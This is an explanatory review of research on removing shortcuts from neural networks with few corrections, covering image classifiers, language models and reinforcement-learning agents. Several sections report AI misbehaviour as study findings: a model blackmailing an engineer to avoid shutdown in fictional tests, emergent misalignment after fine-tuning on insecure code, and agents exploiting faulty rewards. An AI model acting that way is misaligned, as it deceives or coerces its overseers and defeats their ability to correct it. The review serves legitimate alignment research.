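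The study distinguishes three outcomes of training a model on a few challenge examples. If the model then does well on both the original and challenge tests, the original training data lacked such examples. The view that a few examples are enough describes only this outcome. If the model still fails the challenge test, the weakness probably lies in the model. If it passes the challenge test but gets worse at the original task, the two datasets may conflict in some other way, such as how people labelled them. Some challenge sets stopped being difficult after slight exposure, while others stayed hard.

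Min and colleagues applied the idea to word order in 2020. Google's 2018 language model BERT tended to treat two sentences with the same words as having the same meaning. For example, it would label "the doctor thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the doctor". The researchers swapped the subject and object in sentences from the training set and added a small number of the resulting pairs to the training data. BERT became much better at distinguishing sentences by word order and did about as well as before on the original task. It also improved on sentence types that the added pairs did not contain. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT already represented the grammar but that ordinary fine-tuning had not made it use that representation.

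Last-layer retraining has done less well on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "no" and "never" often accompany contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted BERT's last layer on balanced sets of 3,678 pairs, seven times as many examples as on Waterbirds, and raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.9% to 74.7%. When LaBonte and colleagues refitted the last layer on the pairs the model got most wrong, it still classified only 0.2% of them correctly on average. They take this as evidence that the last layer can't fit these pairs unless the features change too. Some of the pairs may also be mislabeled.

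*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) offers an explanation for why a few counterexamples remove some shortcuts but not others. Lovering and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could learn to extract the shortcut and the core feature from a model's internal representations before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned models on data with different shares of counterexamples. The harder the core feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the more counterexamples a model needed to use the core feature. A few hundred may therefore be plenty when both features are about equally easy to extract, but far too few when the shortcut is much easier.

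In 2023, Cruz, Pona and colleagues extended this to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, instead of seeing the right answer. The same two factors, extractability and the share of counterexamples, predicted which feature the model would use. This matters for human feedback because developers often train language models on scores derived from people's preferences.

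### Realigning a misaligned model

The most striking example of a large language model needing few corrections comes from OpenAI. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with 6,000 coding examples and then tried to reverse it. They measured misalignment by asking the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another model grade the answers.

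Fine-tuning on secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples in total. The paper's text gives the total as 120, and a summary in the same paper gives it as 200. The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

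The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on health advice did more to stop the bad habit from spreading to other subjects than to correct the habit itself.

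Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for Waterbirds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one that responds to text by morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made this "toxic persona" feature more active. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment. GPT-4o had already learned the feature from its original training text, so the fine-tuning only had to strengthen it.

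In a follow-up paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Adjusting a single feature reduced this to about 1% in the best cases, without any corrective examples. But in Qwen and one of the Gemma models, adjusting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it across subjects. The experiment supports the idea that the fault lies in how strongly a model uses existing features, but it doesn't provide another estimate of how many corrections are needed.

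Emergent misalignment is only partly like a shortcut. The model has learned a general tendency from 6,000 bad examples, after much more training that encouraged the opposite behaviour. It doesn't rely on a cue in the question, as an image classifier might rely on the water behind a bird. Reversing the tendency restores how the model behaved shortly before, but a classifier that has always relied on the background has no such earlier behaviour to restore.

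The corrections also differ, because only the rare pictures in Waterbirds conflict with the shortcut, whereas almost any helpful and honest answer conflicts with a malicious persona. That would explain why health advice worked nearly as well as code, and it means that correcting the persona doesn't require a search for rare cases. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

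The table below lists the counts. For the first three rows, the labels include all those needed to pick out a balanced set.

| Work | Fault | Examples used | Labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Background, Waterbirds | 532 per fit | 1,199 group labels | Worst group 74.9% → 92.9% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Gender, CelebA | 728 per fit | 19,867 group labels | Worst group 46.9% → 88.3% |
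| Kirichenko and colleagues | Negation words, MultiNLI | 3,678 per fit | 82,462 group labels | Worst group 65.9% → 74.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Background, Waterbirds | about 60 | about 60 group labels | Worst group 69.8% → 87.8% |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Background, Waterbirds | 20 or more | as many class labels, plus group labels to choose settings | Worst group about 72.5% → 93.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Misalignment, corrected with secure code | 140 | 140 correct answers | 0.1% of answers still misaligned |
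| Wang and colleagues | Misalignment, corrected with health advice | 140 | 140 correct answers | 0.5% of answers still misaligned |

### Networks that never learned the core feature

All these small counts depend on the model having already learned the core feature. Alavi ran last-layer retraining on two networks, one of which may not have learned it. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and its task was a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. The second was a smaller network, a ResNet-18, trained from random weights to tell cats from dogs. Its pictures contained four shortcuts (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating), each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time.

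For the correction, Alavi edited the training pictures so that the shortcuts no longer predicted the label.

| Worst-group accuracy | Pretrained network, birds | Network trained from scratch, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Last layer retrained on edited pictures | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole network retrained on edited pictures | 98.2% | 71.3% |

The cats and dogs themselves allow an accuracy of only about 73%, and retraining the whole network came close to that limit. Retraining only the last layer fell far short. A shortage of corrections can't explain this, because all 8,000 training pictures were edited. Alavi concludes that the second network never represented the difference between cats and dogs.

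That may be too strong. On the same task, the group-balanced method of Kirichenko and colleagues reached 43.6%, so the way the last layer is refitted also matters. The two experiments also differ in their pictures, networks and number of shortcuts, so we can't attribute the gap between 95.7% and 19.0% to pretraining alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using the same network and data with and without ImageNet pretraining. Without pretraining, the network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised it only to 53.9%, compared with 92.9% with pretraining. They also put a new last layer on a network that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.7%. Most of the corrected network's ability to recognize birds therefore came from ImageNet, and the few hundred corrections worked because the network had already trained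 on more than a million pictures.

Pretraining isn't always necessary, though. On CelebA, a network that started from random weights reached 85.0% with a new last layer, close to the pretrained network's 88.3%. CelebA has 162,770 training pictures, 34 times as many as Waterbirds, and that is apparently enough for a network to learn to recognize blond hair without pretraining.

A very reliable shortcut can also keep a network from learning the core feature well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch to recognise handwritten digits whose colour predicted the answer. When the colour matched the label 95% of the time, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the shortcut. When the colour always matched, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. The network had learned a good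 deal, but not everything, about the digits' shapes even though colour alone was enough to predict the label.

For some shortcuts, the problem lies in the features, even in a pretrained network. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture more than by shape. When the two conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures whose original textures had been replaced, and the figure rose to 34.0%. A network trained on such pictures from the start classified by shape 81.4% of the time.

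Even where last-layer retraining works, some reliance on the shortcut can remain. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of pictures from nine broad ImageNet classes. The new backgrounds changed 12.5% of the network's answers before the correction and 7.6% after they refitted the last layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds. Some of the remaining changes may come from the unnatural look of the pasted pictures, but by the stricter test that a model should no longer respond to the cue, the correction removed less than half of the problem.

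## The case for corrections that say what is wrong

Labels are an inefficient way to remove a shortcut because they give the right answer without showing what led the model to the wrong one. If a network calls a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird, the label "waterbird" doesn't show whether the bamboo, the light or the bird's pose caused the mistake. The network needs many more labelled pictures before it can identify the background as the cause, while a person can often guess it at once from the picture. In feature feedback, the person gives the right answer and also names a feature that should or shouldn't count.

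Suppose only one of the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50 determines the right answer. An active learner that halves the list of candidates with each label needs 11 labels to find that feature, but it needs only one correction if a person can point to the feature directly.

### The theory of feature feedback

The idea goes back to at least 1990. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, describe early work on document search in which a user who labelled an article "sports" also highlighted a word that indicated the topic, such as "goalie". They also cite theoretical work, including Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), which proved that such highlighting can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs in some situations.

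In 2018, Dasgupta and co-authors analysed a version in which the teacher names a feature that distinguishes two examples, as stripes distinguish a zebra from a horse. The teacher mentally sorts all examples into m kinds, each with a single label. For any two kinds with different labels, some feature is true of every member of one and of no member of the other. Teaching then goes in rounds:

1. The learner predicts the label of a new example and points to an earlier example with that label as its reason.
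2. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that is true of the new example's kind and false of the earlier example's kind.

Suppose the learner labels a woodpecker on water a waterbird and points to a gull on water. The teacher answers "landbird" and names "feet without webbing". The teacher can't name the background, because gulls and woodpeckers each appear on both land and water.

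The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around one example. A new rule covers everything, and each correction narrows it. After the woodpecker, the rule built around the gull becomes "waterbird, unless the feet have no webbing". No woodpecker can trigger that rule again, so each of the other kinds can make it fail only once, which limits the rule to m − 1 corrections. The learner also makes at most one mistake per kind in creating the rules. The total is therefore at most

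m + m(m − 1) = m².

A teacher who thinks in terms of ten kinds of bird needs at most 100 corrections, whether the learner has 2,048 features or two million. Irrelevant features don't add corrections because the teacher never names them. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that no algorithm can do better than order m² corrections in the worst case, where m is the number of kinds, so the number of corrections depends on how complicated the teacher's concept is.

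Their main contribution is to allow for exceptions, such as penguins and platypuses, on which the teacher's feedback may be misleading. Their algorithm adds a condition to a rule only after more than s corrections have named the same feature, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could point to the same misleading feature. With k exceptions in total, the number of mistakes is at most

(m + k) × ((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2).

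For ten kinds, this gives 110 mistakes with no exceptions, 375 with five exceptions that all mislead in different ways, and 915 with five that all mislead in the same way. These are worst-case limits, but they show that a few consistent errors by the teacher can cancel much of the saving.

The theory also assumes that the teacher and the learner share a vocabulary. None of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features is labelled "webbed feet", and a bird expert can't tell which ones respond to webbing. Practical methods need a way to translate between the expert's terms and the network's features.

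### Rules written in words

In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) had developers write corrections as ordinary sentences. One task was to classify reviews as positive or negative with the language model T5-large. Such a model may misread slang like "the tacos were the bomb". Further training on labelled reviews could fix this, but the model might then learn that "bomb" is always praise. In a patch, the developer states when the correction applies, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

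Two added parts of the network, called heads, apply the patch. The gating head estimates the probability g that the patch's condition holds for a given text. The interpreter head makes a new prediction from the text and the patch's consequence. The final prediction is

g × (interpreter head's prediction) + (1 − g) × (original prediction).

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter head gives it 95%, and g is 0.9. The combined prediction is 87.5%. For a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant, g should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged. If there are several patches, the system uses only the one with the highest g. Some patches skip the interpreter head and set the label directly, for example by labeling any zero-star review negative.

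Murty and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on 2 to 128 labelled examples to see how many it took to match the patches. The task in the third dataset below is to decide whether two people in a text are married. Its score, F1, combines the share of married couples the model finds with the share of its "married" answers that are right.

| Dataset | Patches | Original score | Score with patches | Labelled examples needed to match |
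|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the word "star" | 1 | 93.1% | 94.5% | over 100 |
| Reviews containing any of six slang terms | 1 per term | 89.1% | 93.2% | 16 |
| Married couples | 7 | 65.5 F1 | 72.9 F1 | over 100 |

Matching one patch therefore took more than 100 labels on the first dataset, fewer than 3 on the second and more than 14 on the third. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the patch raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. The paper also lists two rules for that dataset, although its comparison counts a single patch.

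The 16 examples did not teach the model what the patches did, even though ordinary labels did well on the slang test. Murty and colleagues also tested both models on sentences that used the same words in their usual sense, such as one about a real bomb. The patched model got all of these right, while the fine-tuned model did significantly worse as the number of examples grew, so training on the labels had replaced one mistake with a new shortcut.

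The seven patches for married couples can't be treated as seven separate corrections. Six of them, used alone, left the score below the original model's. The gating head often applied a patch where its condition did not hold, but it was better at ranking the patches, so having all seven available made it more likely to pick a suitable one. Even then, the chosen patch's condition held in only 43% of the cases where the patch changed the answer.

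Patches also leave the original model intact. Murty and colleagues present this as an advantage, since developers can delete a patch that causes trouble. But the shortcut also remains in the model and can still affect its output whenever the gate fails to apply the patch, so patching does not meet the strictest standards of removal.

### Marked and edited pictures

With images, pointing to what is wrong is often easier than describing it. In the procedure Teso and Kersting (2019) proposed, the system shows a person its prediction and the parts of the input that influenced it most. If the prediction is right for the wrong reason, the person marks the parts that should not count. The system then makes copies of the example with those parts altered and the label unchanged. Schramowski and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of interaction to plant research, where a scientist corrected the network's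 explanations during training. Other methods penalise the network whenever the marked area affects its answer.

All of this depends on the explanation being accurate. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) show a heat map that could lead a viewer to conclude that a network ignored the player when detecting a tennis racket. When they removed the player from the picture, the network no longer detected the racket.

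SPIRE measures how removing objects from pictures changes a network's answers, so that a person can judge each pattern instead of each picture. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-outlined objects, the network recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without them. Hiding the people changed its answer about the racket 63% of the time. SPIRE made the same measurement for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the answer about the other at least 40% of the time. A person therefore needs to make at most 29 judgements, each on whether the network should use one object to recognise the other.

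SPIRE can turn one judgement into many counterexamples. In a set of 200 pictures, 90 might show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. SPIRE adds or removes objects to make 160 more pictures, 80 with only a racket and 80 with only a person. There are then 90 pictures of each kind, so the person no longer predicts the racket.

The gains from correction varied widely. When Plumb and colleagues corrected all the patterns in COCO together, average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, rose only from 46.2 to 47.3 on data where the shortcuts no longer helped. In a simpler task, telling runways from streets, the network relied on aeroplanes, and correcting this one pattern raised average precision from 48.9 to 83.2.

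How a system uses the feedback also matters. In controlled tests on eight pairs of objects, SPIRE gave better accuracy on strong shortcuts than methods that penalise reliance on marked areas. It also worked when the shortcut was the absence of an object, such as when a network learns that a picture with a cat won't contain a tie. Most of the other methods did not help in those cases.

### Judging the network's own features

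People can also inspect the features that a network has learned and decide which ones it should use. This is difficult with a standard ResNet-50 because all 2,048 of its features can contribute to every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, refitted the last layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This left 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet and lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

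They then tested whether people could understand the result. Annotators saw five of the features used for an unnamed class and chose which of three pictures the network would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the reduced layer and 36% of the time with the original one. Guessing would give 33%.

Using the reduced layer, Wong and colleagues also found a correction that had gone wrong. An earlier language model for detecting toxic comments had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, so its developers trained a new version to remove this bias. The new version instead treated the same words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences made the version with the reduced layer classify them as harmless 74% of the time, and the standard version 62% of the time. A teacher who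 misjudges the penalty can reverse a shortcut in the same way, by pushing a weight past zero.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, inspected all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way. They combined the last layer's features into components that capture the main differences among the training pictures of a class. For each class, one researcher looked at ten components, each shown with a computer-generated image that strongly activated it and the five training pictures that activated it most. One component for hummingbirds responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

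The researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class, 13 hours in total, and found 337 suspected shortcuts. A second person confirmed 322 of them, in 233 classes. That is about 31 components inspected, or two and a half minutes of work, for every confirmed shortcut.

No retraining followed. The researchers' correction, SpuFix, subtracts a flagged component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

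new score = old score − (sum of the positive contributions of the flagged components).

To test it, they collected pictures that showed only the shortcut, such as a feeder without a hummingbird, for 100 of the classes. They measured how often a network gave the class a higher probability for a real picture of it than for a shortcut-only picture. SpuFix raised this from 63.0% to 76.3% in the network they had inspected, and reduced its ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. They also transferred the judgements to other networks by finding the direction in each that best matched a flagged component. The gains there were much smaller, such as from 88.2% to 90.7% in one strong network and from 91.9% to 92.5% in another. Thirteen hours of judgements reduced reliance on hundreds of shortcuts but did not eliminate it.

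In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues came closer to full removal in a language model. They trained a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a balanced test set, the classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 24.4%.

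Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 67 internal features that affected the classifier's answers. They read passages that strongly activated each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant, many of them related to gender, and worst-group accuracy rose to 76.0%. Further training on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses raised it to 89.0%, close to the 91.9% of a classifier trained on balanced data.

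The further training also tested whether the shortcut would return. The new training data rewarded the use of gender as strongly as before, but afterwards the classifier's answers matched gender only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With the gender features switched off, the classifier apparently had little left to relearn the shortcut from. This protection lasts only while those features stay off, and features that the autoencoders miss could still carry information about gender.

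People may not have to make all these judgements themselves. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure with a language model as judge and extended it to Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. The computation needed to find the candidate features is also falling. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) infer from recorded activity which features influence one another, without intervening on them one by one. They report comparable accuracy with much less computation on a task that tests whether a model's learning carries over to different data.

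### One instruction for a whole training set

Newer language models can follow written instructions without special heads, so a single sentence can apply to an entire training set. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to rely on the shortcut during training and drop the instruction afterwards.

In one experiment, researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. To each training prompt they added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, without any counterexamples or corrected labels.

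Their explanation is that training changes a model only to the extent that its answers differ from the training data. If the instruction already makes the model favour ambiance, the data give it little reason to learn that habit for itself. In simplified form,

lasting change in reliance = k × (reliance the data reward − reliance the instruction already produces),

where k measures how well the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the data reward a reliance of 0.8, the instruction alone produces 0.7, and k is 1, training adds only 0.1. The evidence fits this account. Across the prompts for this task, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the shortcut before training and how well it protected against it was 0.90. Instructions that named a different category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

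The method is sensitive to wording, though. In a separate experiment on models that agree with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. The sentiment model also relied more on ambiance when a later prompt told it to, so it could still use the shortcut even though it had learned not to by default. Because the instruction has to be present during training, the method can prevent a shortcut but can't by itself repair a model that already has one.

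### Teaching the reasons for an answer

A correction can also explain why an answer is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, compared such explanations with plain demonstrations. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 tended to take harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured the average rate of such actions over three kinds of test.

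The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), in which an AI faced similar temptations and did not give in. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice lowered the rate to about 3%. Increasing this second dataset to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

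A different dataset achieved the same result with 3 million tokens, 28 times fewer. Its examples showed an AI giving careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so they did not resemble the tests. The quality of the explanations was crucial. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and without that step the rate was 19%.

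These figures support the view that models learn more from reasons than from answers alone, but they don't show how many human corrections are needed. Claude wrote the training examples, while humans mainly supplied the principles and designed the process. The advice data also differed from the demonstrations in subject and format, so the 28-fold saving can't be attributed to the explanations alone. As with emergent misalignment, the fault was a broad tendency rather than reliance on one cue.

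### The work behind a short correction

The counts for these methods, like those for group labels, leave out the work of finding the shortcut, and most also leave out a lot of technical preparation.

| Method | Human judgements | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Language patches | 1 to 7 rules per dataset | 10 to 20 inspected errors, two trained heads |
| SPIRE on COCO | up to 29 patterns | outlines of the objects in the photographs |
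| SpuFix | 10 components for each of 1,000 classes | a network whose components people can visualise |
| Feature removal by Marks and colleagues | 67 features | sparse autoencoders for the model |
| Inoculation prompting | 1 sentence, chosen from 6 | knowledge of the shortcut before training |

Having to find the shortcut first matters most for patches and inoculation prompts, because whoever writes them must be able to describe the shortcut. The other three methods produce a list of candidates, and a person only has to recognise which ones are irrelevant. Marks and colleagues, for example, did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem. But the list can contain only what the method can detect. On COCO, SPIRE can test only objects that someone has outlined, so it would miss a shortcut based on lighting.

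The model also needed separate training before it could use patches. Murty and colleagues wrote templates for the kinds of patches they expected and generated artificial reviews to go with them. Some reviews contained made-up words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so that the model had to consult the patch. Without these words, accuracy on a test of patches that supplied information fell from 70.6% to 55.6%. The training also lowered the model's score on the married-couples task from 65.5 to 61.4 before anyone applied a patch.

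Developers do this preparation once and can then add patches without further training, as long as the new patches resemble the templates. Murty and colleagues expect poor results for entirely new types, such as a patch that requires counting. Diagnosis, however, must be repeated for each new fault. For the married couples, writing seven patches required inspecting 20 errors. If each inspection and each patch counts as one unit, the total is 27, far fewer than the 100 or more labels needed to match the patches. For the slang terms, the total is 16 to 26 units against 16 labels, so the patches no longer require fewer units, but they still avoid the new shortcut that the labels introduced.

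## The case for choosing which errors to correct

Most labels do nothing to remove a shortcut, because the shortcut and the core feature usually give the same answer. In the Waterbirds training set, they disagree on 5% of the pictures, so someone who labels 100 pictures at random gets, on average, only five where the two disagree. There is a 31% chance that the 100 pictures include no waterbirds on land, the rarest group.

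Suppose a share q of the cases separates the two rules, and some method of selection picks those cases r times as often as chance would. Then n labels contain

n × q × r

useful ones. Since r can't exceed 1/q, selection can multiply the useful labels by at most 20 when 5% of cases separate the rules, and by at most 100 when 1% do. It helps most when counterexamples are rare, as long as the collection contains some.

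The other 95 labels have some value, since the ridge learner described earlier needed examples of gulls on water as well as gulls on land before it stopped relying on the background. But a training set usually already contains thousands of ordinary examples, so there is little reason to label more.

### Labelling what the model is least sure about

People can't pick out counterexamples by hand until they know what the shortcut is. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) used the model to pick them. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on a few labelled pictures and ran it on a large unlabelled pool. They then got labels for the pictures where the network's top prediction had the lowest probability, added those pictures to the training set, retrained the network, and repeated the process.

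On Waterbirds, letting the network select which pictures to label took a fifth as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. With equal numbers of labels, accuracy on a balanced set of pictures was 11 points higher, mainly because of a 25-point gain on birds with mismatched backgrounds. The network selected far more of these pictures than random selection would have, although it was given no information that backgrounds mattered.

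The two-part score from earlier suggests why. If the bird contributes 1 point and the background 0.8, an ordinary picture scores 1.8 and a counterexample 0.2, which logistic regression turns into probabilities of 86% and 55%. Even if the background contributes 3 points, the network is 98% sure on ordinary pictures and 88% sure of its wrong answer on counterexamples, so selection by uncertainty still picks the counterexamples first. But if the network has no useful bird features, it is equally sure about both kinds, and its uncertainty can't help find the counterexamples. This fits another of the paper's results, that selection by uncertainty brought no benefit or did harm in networks without pretraining.

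The saving was smaller on Treeperson, a set of unedited photographs in which the task is to tell whether a person is present. Buildings appear in 90% of the training pictures with people, and trees in 90% of those without. Selecting the pictures the network was unsure about took 1.6 times fewer labels, although a perfect selector could have found ten times as many counterexamples as random selection. A network can also be unsure because a person is small or half hidden, and labeling such pictures may do little to correct the shortcut.

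Unlike many counts in earlier sections, these don't depend on a hidden set of labels for choosing settings. Tamkin and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings and stopped each round of training when the loss fell to 0.1% of its starting value.

They also tested two datasets without a known shortcut, so those results show only a general saving in labels. Selection needed 1.8 times fewer labels to identify animals in wildlife-camera photographs, and 1.3 times fewer to predict the star ratings of product reviews. Google's 2025 work on curating examples for expert labellers and Van Roy and co-authors' work on learning from preferences as they come in also concern general savings, because both aim to reach a given overall quality with less feedback. Neither tests whether a particular shortcut has gone, and a model could reach that quality while keeping its shortcut.

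### Asking where possible explanations disagree

In imitation learning, an agent learns by copying an expert's recorded actions, but it may copy them for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from video of the road and the dashboard. The network can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

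The researchers created the same fault in standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the agent's input. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, this gives three inputs, and any subset of them could be what the expert responds to, so there are 2³ = 8 possible explanations. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and 16,384 possible explanations. Their method finds the right one as follows:

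1. Train one network on the recordings while hiding random subsets of the inputs, so that it learns a way of acting for every subset.
2. Run the network with different subsets hidden, and find the situations in which the resulting actions differ most.
3. Ask the expert what to do in those situations.
4. Estimate from the answers how much each input helps to predict the expert, and keep the inputs that help.

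The method found the right inputs in both tasks with few queries (20 in one MountainCar experiment). DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the agent gets into, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar scores on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Finding the right inputs is a strict measure of shortcut removal, because the corrected agent can't respond to a misleading input it no longer receives.

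The savings depend on having inputs that a person could list separately. When de Haan and colleagues replaced MountainCar's three inputs with mixtures of them, the score after 20 queries fell from −140 to −165. On three Atari video games, where the input is an image, expert queries didn't work at all. Trying out the candidate explanations in the game and comparing total scores did work, which suggests that agreement with the expert was a poor guide to good play. The expert in all these experiments was a trained program.

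### Moving the coin

Agents can also learn the wrong goal even when the score they are trained on is correct. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

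The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more levels reduced it further. With the usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is 2,000 levels.

Any score on this test needs a baseline, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, an agent trained in the ordinary way collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points more often than an agent that moved right and jumped at random.

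The game generates its levels and awards the points automatically, so moving 2,000 coins takes hardly more work than moving one, and the 2,000 levels aren't a count of human corrections. Langosco and colleagues also included these levels from the start of training, so their result shows how to prevent a shortcut. An agent that has already learned one might need more of these levels.

The percentage also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Counterexamples make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set, and the network still learned to rely on the background. One possible reason is that a network can memorise 240 pictures more easily than how to play 2,000 levels.

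The range of positions where the goal appears in training also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had been spread over quite a large region.

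*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare cases have so little influence. Suppose the best score on every level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training never finds a perfect agent, and if it can end 0.01 points short of the best average score, it can produce this one.

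Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, which is defined as

regret = best possible score − agent's score.

An agent that ignores the cheese can have a regret of 1 on a level where the cheese has moved, so a program that searches for high-regret levels will keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to find the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of the best result on this objective, the agent falls short by at most ε on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were better than training on random levels at preventing the agent from learning the wrong goal, though not in every case.

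The method works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. But it requires access to levels that distinguish the two goals, and a reliable score on each of them. A game produces that score automatically, whereas with most human feedback, people have to provide it.

### Repairing a reward that an agent exploits

Sometimes the score itself is wrong. Developers often train agents on a proxy reward, a scoring rule that stands in for what people want, and the agent finds a way to score highly without doing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the faulty rule and learn a correction to it from preferences:

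repaired reward = proxy reward + g.

Here g is a neural network that gives a correction for each step the agent takes, and it starts at zero. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record k runs by this agent and k runs by a reference policy, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations.
3. Obtain a preference for each of the k² pairs made up of one run from each.
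4. Refit g to all the preferences collected so far.

The method needs no separate search for errors in the reward, because training drives the agent towards whatever the reward overvalues. The agent's runs therefore contain many steps that need correcting, and the reference policy provides alternatives to them.

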